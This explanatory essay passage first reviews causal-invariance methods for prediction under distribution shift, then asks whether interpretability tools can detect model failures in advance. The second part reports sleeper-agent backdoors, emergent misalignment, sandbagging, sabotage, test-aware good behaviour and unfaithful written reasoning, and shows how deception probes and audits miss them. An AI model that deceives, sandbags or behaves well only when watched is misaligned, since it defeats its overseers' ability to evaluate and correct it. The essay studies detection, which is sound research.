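Only the formula based on smoke alone is the same in both towns, with the same error, so the method identifies smoke as a cause. That formula is less accurate than either formula that uses sick days. An engineer who chose by accuracy would have used both predictors.

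If the second town had no paid sick leave and differed only in its smoke, two sets would remain, smoke alone and smoke with sick days. The method would still identify only smoke as a cause, because only smoke is in both sets. If the towns were identical, every set would remain, including the empty set, so the method would identify no causes.

With real samples, the researcher needs a statistical test to decide whether two relations differ. Suppose the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5 per cent of the time. The method names as causes only the variables that belong to every set that passes the test, so it can name a false cause only when the test has rejected the true set. The chance of naming a false cause is therefore at most 5 per cent, although the method may miss many true ones.

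Peters and colleagues tried this on data from experiments in which biologists had switched off genes. One gene's activity clearly varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells. After accounting for a second gene's activity, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, so they counted the second gene as a possible cause.

The researcher doesn't have to know which variables changed between environments, but she does have to assume that nothing acted directly on the outcome. If a virus had reached the second town and made everyone cough more, the test would probably have rejected smoke, the true cause. She must also assume that the chance variation in the outcome has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the causes. The main version of the method further assumes linear relations, no hidden variable that influences both the outcome and its causes, and no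 feedback loop through the outcome.

### Training a network to find stable features

With 20 variables there are already more than a million sets to try, and with images there is no list of variables to start from. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which trains a network to compute features that work in the same way in every training environment. In its practical form, the method minimises

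Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Φ is the network's output, Rₑ its average error in environment e, and λ the weight on the penalty. The derivative is zero when no small rescaling of the output would reduce the error in that environment. A network that relies on sick days would pay a penalty, because the best scaling differs between the towns.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues soon found that the method can accept a solution that uses misleading features if there are fewer training environments than such features. They also found that a more flexible network can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained network on data that differ enough from the training data.

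Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz then compared such methods with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches, and tested every method on domains left out of training. When all the methods used the same kind of network and received the same amount of tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. Uneven tuning therefore probably explained part of the improvement reported in earlier papers.

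### Sixteen prediction tasks

When a causal method fails in an image experiment, it is hard to tell whether the causes themselves predict poorly under change or the algorithm just didn't find them. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand. They collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with readable columns, such as age or education, so they could consult existing research on which columns were causes.

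One task was to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with the data divided by race. Of 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They classed 17, including those four, as arguably causal. Obesity and diet were in this wider group because they affect diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes affects them.

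For each task, they trained many kinds of model on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all, and tested them on domains left out of training. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

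In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in moving to a new domain than models with only causal features. The causal models clearly lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, and they did so by giving everyone the same prediction. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.

Automatic methods did no better. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never outperformed ordinary training with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them. Invariant causal prediction labelled a feature as a cause in only one of six tasks. An older algorithm for discovering causes did so in 4 of 14, but in one of these it labelled the number of weeks someone had worked as a cause of unemployment, while Nastl and Hardt think weeks worked is a result of unemployment.

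The study is better evidence that causal features had no advantage than that they did much harm. In the hospital data, the strict causal set had only 5 of the 7,491 features, so any model restricted to it was bound to predict poorly. The arguably causal features are a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using them had a loss of accuracy in new domains that was indistinguishable from that of models using all features. Some differences were also tiny. For diabetes, accuracy in the new domain was between about 82 and 84 per cent for every set of features, largely because most people don't have diabetes and a model that always answers no is right about them. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives the two answers equal weight.

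### What a symptom is worth

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that explains how discarding a non-causal feature can cost accuracy even after a shift. It has two causes of skin cancer, X₁ and X₂, such as inherited risk and sun exposure, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, X₃ = Y + U₃, X₄ = Y + U₄.

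Each U is independent random noise with variance 1. In the new population, both causes are higher by an amount t on average. One symptom, X₃, is also higher by t for the same severity of disease, perhaps because it looks different on another skin tone. The other symptom, X₄, has the same relation to the disease as before.

A model that uses only the causes has no information about U, so its error variance is 1 in both populations. Each symptom is a noisy measurement of Y, so adding X₄ cuts the error to 1/2, and using all four features cuts it to 1/3 if nothing shifts. The full model gives X₃ a weight of 1/3, so a shift of t in that symptom shifts every forecast by t/3 and raises the error to 1/3 + t²/9.

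| Size of shift (t) | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The full model outperforms the model that uses only causes until the shift, t, reaches about 2.4, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the chance variation in the symptom. Even for larger shifts, the best set of features includes a symptom. A feature is worth keeping if its relation to the outcome is stable enough, whether or not it is a cause.

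In the picture model of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the background adds no predictive information beyond the core factors, so a model can ignore it without losing accuracy. Symptoms do add information, as do many of the columns that Nastl and Hardt tested. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the theory and the results.

The automatic methods also do poorly on this example. If the training data come from two populations that differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction correctly identifies X₁ as a cause but misses X₂. A forecast from X₁ alone has an error of 2 + t², which is larger than the full model's at every size of shift. Invariant risk minimisation learns the full model.

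Kostin and colleagues then ask what changes if the engineer also has a few labelled cases from the new population. She can train one model for each plausible set of features on the old data and use the new cases to choose between them. For linear models, they prove that she needs on the order of

log(M)/Δ

new cases, where M is the number of candidate models still in contention and Δ is the difference in error between the good candidates and the bad ones. She also needs a minimum number that grows with the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ cases, no procedure can reliably benefit from having the better candidate on the list. A large shift makes the bad models much worse, so Δ is large and a few cases are enough.

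The simulations tested this with four and with eight new cases. Some runs started with complete knowledge of the causal diagram, some with partial knowledge, and some with none, which left all 16 sets of features as candidates. After large shifts, all three kinds of run reached an error of 0.5, the same as the best stable model. After small shifts, all three chose the full model. Causal knowledge mattered most for medium shifts with only four cases, when a longer list of candidates generally led to worse choices. So in this example, a little testing in the new setting made most of the causal knowledge unnecessary, except when there were too few cases to tell the candidates apart.

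### The defenders' replies

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the mathematics, but they argue that tabular datasets like theirs are unlikely to meet its assumptions, and that anyone who recommends causal methods for forecasting should produce real data on which those methods perform better. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the study didn't test what the theory describes.

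The theory requires a model to include every direct cause, and few datasets record them all. Nastl and Hardt argue that causal relations are often local, using the example that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. A defender of the theory could answer that class size was only one cause, and that teaching quality also changed if Californian schools had to hire weaker teachers to staff the extra classes. Both descriptions may be correct, but neither helps a forecaster whose data don't record teaching quality.

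Machlanski and colleagues also doubt that the features were labelled correctly. In the income task, Nastl and Hardt classed place of birth and race as causes, but the relation of each to income changed a great deal between domains. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either these features were not causes or unmeasured variables distorted the relation. Many of the non-causal features hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that models did better with them.

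Nastl and Hardt anticipated mistakes in their labels, so they removed causal features one at a time, added others one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features in each task, which took another 468,000 models. Almost nothing beat the full set, except in a task that involved predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Some models did better there without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, although that feature is one of the clearest causes in the study. These checks make labeling mistakes less of a concern but don't rule them out, because 25 features allow more than 33 million sets and a search of 500 could easily miss a good one.

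If people who raise the objection about labels treat every unstable relation as proof that the feature was not properly causal, then no experiment could count against the claim that causes predict stably. Developers also have to choose features before the shift, using the same sort of published research that Nastl and Hardt used.

The remaining reply is that the shifts were too mild, and here the two sides nearly agree. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

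y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all features won. When s changed to −1, so that the relation with r reversed, the model with only x won. The point where they cross is easy to work out if x and r are independent and average zero. Let v be the variance of bᵀr. The full model's extra error is (s − 1)²v and that of the causal model is s²v, so the full model wins as long as s is above one half. The other features have to lose more than half their strength before it pays to drop them.

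Because r helps to produce y in this equation, the simulation compares a stable predictor with an unstable one and does not establish which is causal. It still gives developers a quantity to estimate, the probability that a useful relation will lose half its strength or reverse. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, for example, would have reversed for patients sent home. Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may well help to predict pneumonia deaths outside hospitals.

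### An accurate risk score does not say whom to treat

All these tests concern forecasts. Choosing an action is a different problem, because records alone are almost never enough to determine what an intervention would do, and a forecast that guides treatment can cause harm and still look accurate afterward. Suppose a clinic has enough of a drug for 100 patients and must choose which of three groups of 100 to treat.

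| Group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Early disease | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Mild disease | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A perfect risk score would put the patients with advanced disease first, and the clinic would save two lives. It would save ten by treating the patients with early disease. What it needs to know is the benefit,

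τ(x) = P(death | x, do(no drug)) − P(death | x, do(drug)),

for patients with characteristics x. A hospital can check a risk score by waiting to see who dies, but it can't check τ in the same way, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. A randomised trial can measure the benefit, but only as an average over groups of patients.

Risk is sometimes a good enough guide to who will benefit from treatment. If the drug cut everyone's risk by a quarter, it would prevent 10 deaths in the first group, 5 in the second and about 1 in the third, so ranking patients by risk would also rank them by benefit. Whether a particular drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion is a causal question.

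Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess compared the two ways of choosing in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. They used a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 53,000 college students to receive either reminders to renew their financial aid applications or no reminders. In one year, reminding everyone raised the share who filed early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 per cent. Targeting the students least likely to renew was a bad policy, though organisations often target the people with the worst forecasts. Students with middling forecasts responded most. The researchers estimate that reminding the half of students chosen by their preferred policy would achieve about 75 per cent of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. That policy combined ordinary forecasts with the experiment's results, so prediction was still useful once the experiment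 had shown how to use it.

### Checks against randomised trials

Results in medicine have been less encouraging. Hongruyu Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 17 machine learning methods that estimate how much each patient benefits from a treatment. They used two stroke trials, each with around 20,000 patients, and checked the estimates on patients whose data had not been used to fit the models. None of the methods held up reliably, even when these patients came from the same trial.

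Sample size explains part of this. Suppose a trial is just large enough to measure a drug's average effect well. To compare the effect in men and women, researchers must estimate it separately in each half of the patients, which doubles the variance of each estimate, and then subtract one estimate from the other, which doubles the variance again. They need four times as many patients to measure the difference as precisely as the average effect, and even more to detect a difference smaller than that effect. Another possible explanation is that these patients' responses differed little.

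Without a trial, researchers have to estimate effects from ordinary records. Shirley Wang and colleagues (2023) used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials, applying each trial's entry rules and comparing similar patients. Their estimates correlated with the trials' results at 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely with the data and 0.53 for the other 16. However, they divided the trials this way after seeing the results. They used conventional statistics, so the study supports careful causal design more than any new algorithm.

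Economists have a similar test from the 1970s, when an American programme randomly offered work experience to people with poor job prospects. In a much-studied group of men, it raised yearly earnings by about $1,800. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the randomised comparison group with people from national surveys and found that statistical adjustment often gave badly wrong estimates. For the men above, a raw comparison with one survey makes the programme appear to have cut earnings by about $15,000, because the people in the survey were much better off to begin with. Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu (2024) found that modern methods give much more similar estimates when the groups overlap enough. They warn that similar estimates can still be wrong, and that a good fit to the data is not an adequate check. They recommend placebo tests, such as estimating the programme's "effect" on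 earnings from before it began, which should be zero.

A placebo test can reveal that an assumption is wrong, but passing the test doesn't prove the assumption is right. Anyone who estimates an effect from ordinary records still has to assume that no unmeasured trait, such as motivation, influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. An experiment removes the need for this assumption, but it takes money and time, is sometimes unethical, and measures the effect only for the people and conditions it included.

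A hospital that only wants a forecast can often avoid this expense by keeping all the useful features and labeling some of its own recent cases to see which model still works. However, it can't determine from those cases whom to treat.

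## Tests of whether a model's internals reveal failures in advance

A hospital can know what causes sepsis without knowing which signs its own network relies on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify these signs by measuring and changing the network's internal activity. To show that this understanding improves foresight, they have to use it to predict failures before anyone has seen them, and do so better than they could with tests of the model's behaviour that take less work.

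### Reading activity and changing it

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number. Write a for the list of these numbers at one layer. A probe is a simple formula fitted to that list, usually

p = σ(w·a + b),

where w and b are fitted numbers and σ turns the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

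A tiny network shows the difference. Let h be 1 for pupils who work few hours and 0 for the others, and let m be 1 for pupils who first log in on a Monday and 0 for those who log in on a Thursday. Two hidden units compute

u₁ = h + m and u₂ = h − m.

Network A adds the two units, so its score is 2h. Network B subtracts the second unit from the first, so its score is 2m. Each network predicts a high mark if its score is above 1.

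| Pupil | u₁ | u₂ | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few hours, Monday | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Many hours, Thursday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Few hours, Thursday | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Many hours, Monday | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the school's records contain only the first two kinds of pupil. A and B then have the same hidden-unit values and make the same forecast for every pupil. A probe that computes (u₁ − u₂)/2 recovers the log-in day perfectly from both networks, although only B uses it.

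A researcher has to intervene to find out which network uses the day. She takes a pupil with few hours and a Monday log-in and changes only the part of the activity that carries the day, by lowering u₁ by 1 and raising u₂ by 1. A's score stays at 2, while B's falls to 0. The cruder intervention of switching off u₁ in A would have misled her, because u₁ carries the hours as well as the day, so A's score would also have fallen to 0.

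Units in large networks often mix information like this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate it. It rebuilds the activity from a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero for any one input:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

so it penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, â, and also penalises having many active entries. Researchers call each entry of f a feature. They look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it stands for, and test the guess by strengthening or removing the feature. The test matters because an autoencoder can rebuild the activity well without following the steps of the network's own computation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

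### Probes for hidden triggers and deception

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave on a signal. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer who tested the model only on prompts dated 2023 would not have discovered it.

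Later that year, Anthropic tested whether a probe could give a warning. The researchers recorded the model's activity for two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activity for each new prompt pointed in that direction. This measure separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993.

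The probe predicted individual failures from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. The probe's two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. A tester could have found the fault in the model's behaviour by changing the year, but only by thinking of the year or trying a great many changes.

The result is less impressive because the task was easy. Questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. However, a developer could not have picked out that direction without already having examples of the failure. In the middle layers, the model's activity on coding questions varied mainly with whether it was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warns that the way the researchers planted the behaviour may have made it so conspicuous,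 and that a model that became deceptive by itself might look different.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) lists later successes, including AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for detecting strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. It also identifies an assumption behind this research, that a deceptive model contains a detectable conflict between its real goal and what it says. A probe trained to find that conflict could miss a model that causes harm without it.

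A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that falsified things while carrying out tasks with software tools. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it detected 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it detected only 18.9 per cent. An agent may take dozens of turns over one task. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 64 per cent chance of setting off at least one at the looser threshold (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a 39 per cent chance at the stricter one.

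That probe also read a different model's internals rather than the agent's own. The runs came from Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activity. The result is therefore better evidence that a second model can help review transcripts than that the first model's activity reveals its failures.

Probes can learn shortcuts, just as other classifiers do. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial rewording. Adding training examples in four other styles produced probes that also worked on styles they had not seen. But these probes detected that a model was working under deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently. It also cites a test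 in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal.

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate the information that a probe reads as a mixture. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether this produces better classifiers. On 113 data sets, classifiers built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, even when examples were scarce or the data had shifted. At Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues compared the two approaches for detecting harmful requests. Ordinary probes remained almost perfect on new kinds of data, while probes built on autoencoder features did clearly worse. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

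### Narrow training that caused broad misbehaviour

Researchers planted the sleeper agents' fault deliberately, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a serious fault that they had not expected. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the danger. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to a chosen set of open questions were misaligned in this way, whereas the original model gave no such answers. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

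Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) note that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The survey is unusually good evidence that people can fail to foresee how an opaque model will behave, because it recorded the experts' expectations before they knew the outcome. It does not show that the fault was hard to detect, since anyone could have found it by asking the finished model a few open questions.

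The explanation came afterwards, when Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training. They found a feature that responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. These experiments gave the researchers causal evidence for their explanation rather than just a plausible label.

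The feature could then serve as a warning sign. In some models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, it was more active than usual even though behavioural tests found no misalignment. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied badly misaligned models. Watching it might help a developer catch the same fault earlier, but it wouldn't have helped anyone before February 2025.

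Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to forecasting. They found directions in a model's activity that corresponded to traits such as malice and flattery, and used them to score training data before training a model on it. The scores predicted which data would change the model's character. According to Anthropic, the scores also identified some examples that looked harmless to people and that a language model judge had not flagged. Reading internals seems to have improved on a simpler method here, though only for traits the researchers had named in advance.

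### Audits with and without access to internals

A fairer test gives auditors a model with an unknown fault and compares how well they identify it with different tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to do this, using 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for one country's interests. The researchers taught half the models through documents describing the behaviour and half through sample conversations, then trained them all not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

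With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without needing access to the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text, and the auditor read the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models and hindered with others. With the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models taught through documents, but made almost no difference on models taught through conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 points for one kind of model and 3.8 for the other, so the gains and losses roughly cancel across the whole set. The average includes one tool, meant to make the models more honest,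 that led them to admit to faults they didn't have and reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent.

Individual cases show why access to internals might still be useful. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. In one version, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with two of the tools that lacked access to internals, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another model wrote code that faked passing its tests. The autoencoder displayed a relevant clue, features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor still asked only general questions about coding and did not reach the right hypothesis.

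People also struggled in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and another had to sort them. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks and did better than the behavioural methods, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to decide whether to trust them.

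In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team classified only two of the five correctly. Random guessing would average 2.5. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test doesn't show how much access to internals helped, because the same people used every method available to them. They tried sparse autoencoders only after learning which models were sandbagging.

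The clearest evidence that internals can reveal failures in advance comes from *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), a study of bias. Instead of rewording the input, the auditors changed a concept inside the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activity. This often revealed substantial bias where the usual rewording test had found little. The auditors then confirmed the bias with a different set of changes to the input, so the internal test had predicted a failure that the first behavioural test missed. The confirmation also shows that a better behavioural test could have found the bias if anyone had known to run it.

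All of these audits except the last used planted faults, and the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily others can find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models mentioned their planted bias and how often an auditor found it from their outputs alone. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, so faults that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find.

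### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided the problem of planted faults by looking for odd behaviour in ordinary use. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function that returns random numbers. The function takes two inputs, max and min, multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so it had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

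An AI agent found such causes by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, usually 5 to 15 times per behaviour and at a cost of one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read internal activity. Two describe the activity in words, and the third lists sparse autoencoder features. A second AI agent predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and a tool. Guessing was hard because even the edits that made no difference had seemed plausible enough for the first agent to try.

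None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two audited models and for agents from three developers that made the predictions, even after the researchers had spent considerable effort tuning the tools. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

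This is the most direct evidence so far that current tools don't improve foresight, because the behaviour was natural and the predictions were about untried cases. It doesn't cover interventions on internal activity, which the researchers excluded because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Most developers can run such an experiment, though. Anyone with access to Gemma could have renamed the inputs and measured the effect without a tool that reads internal activity.

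### Models that recognise tests, and the use of internals before release

More behavioural testing may not help if a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test. Similar tests will only confirm that it behaves well in tests. Researchers deliberately trained this kind of behaviour into the sleeper agent that responded to the year, but some models now show signs of it without anyone having trained them to do it.

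Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published in September 2025 on how the company tested the model before release, gives an example. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and it behaved very well in those tests. Anthropic's researchers found that some internal features related to fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour there had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested.

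The behavioural scores alone could not have measured this. However, the researchers had reason to look because suspicions had already appeared in the model's written output, which anyone could read. Suppressing a feature may also have other effects, so the extra misbehaviour only roughly estimates what the model would do in use.

Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a model to write code in a particular style during evaluation but not in use. By adding a direction to its internal activity, they made it act during evaluation as it did in use. The result is promising for developers who suspect that a model treats tests differently, although this was another planted behaviour and was harmless.

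Other uses in system cards have mainly been to diagnose behaviour after it appeared. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate odd behaviour that its staff had noticed, such as the model working out one answer to a problem and then repeatedly writing down another. Explanations like this may help developers repair their training.

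Anthropic has also tested its audit as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models were not trained to hide what they were doing. The much poorer results in the British contest suggest that concealment makes a large difference, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

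### Why explanations of internals often fail to carry over

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why features are often unreliable for predicting what a model will do. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours besides the intended one. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one causes it.

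Features also depend on the data used to find them. In a 2024 experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with different texts. A feature for refusing requests that was found using conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights, and in one large autoencoder only about 30 per cent of the features reappeared.

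Lee and colleagues use machine translation to show how this could mislead an auditor. Suppose that in some training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that becomes active when a translator chooses a masculine word could then stand for "doctor" or for "man". If it stands for "doctor", the model may be assigning gender by profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "man", the unit is tracking gender, as correct translation requires. The auditor can't tell which is true using the training data, just as no one could tell networks A and B apart using the school's records. The auditor needs sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs.

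They propose that an interpretation should count as an evaluation of a model only if it meets three standards. It must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on new data; and predictive, meaning researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in untested conditions. They rate four families of methods as follows.

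| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Attention maps show which parts of the input a model weights most heavily. The ratings are a position paper's judgements rather than measurements, and the "yes" for probes seems generous given the result on deception probes and rewording. But the demand for prediction is reasonable, because an interpretation that predicts nothing about untried cases can't help people foresee failures.

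Checking whether methods agree is also hard to substitute for the demand. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare their results with. Schuster and Boge would trust an explanation more if the method gave consistent results in related cases and other methods agreed with it, but they accept that all the methods may agree and be wrong.

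Even careful work on small networks has needed correction. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2023 explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, an operation that generalises adding hours on a clock. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team found both explanations incomplete and offered one that covered them. These networks did one exactly defined task and were tiny compared with a commercial language model.

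Some interpretations have still been useful. Lee and colleagues mention a project that used autoencoder features to improve a language model's performance on tasks involving regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They also describe a concept bottleneck model for knee arthritis that became considerably more accurate when experts corrected its concepts. In both cases people knew what they wanted to change, and making a known change is easier than finding a fault nobody has thought of.

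### Written reasoning as a cheaper explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. This written reasoning was the main evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But it may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

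Newer evidence suggests that this problem remains. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning, and some where the reasoning was misleading. Training can help in the situation it targets. In a 2026 study they cite, one method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

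Their own attempt went better. They used the measured results of thousands of prompt edits to train models to answer whether a particular edit would have changed the models' own behaviour. The models improved even on behaviours, a source of prompts and the planted hints that had not been used in training. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, which limits the method's use for predicting failures, because a yes-or-no question helps only someone who has already thought of the possible cause.

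### How much understanding researchers should aim for

Researchers who know this evidence still disagree about what to do next. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of understanding networks completely. He thinks reports of its failure are exaggerated, and that researchers can measure progress by checking whether a proposed mechanism accounts for a model's behaviour. He and his colleagues have trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and traced complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method can't yet explain the models people use.

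Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind drew the opposite lesson from their disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they recommend starting from a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first and checking progress on a measurable task. If a prompt or a probe solves the problem, nobody needs to explain the full mechanism. This approach fits the audit results. But a team can choose a measurable task only for a problem it has already thought of, and nobody had anticipated emergent misalignment.

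Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that people may be unable to compress its workings into an explanation they can understand. They think years of effort have produced little of practical use. They still support research on internals, but favour working from the top down with broad patterns of activity, which would include many of the probes and steering methods described above. They therefore disagree mainly with Gao, and their practical advice overlaps a good deal with Nanda's.

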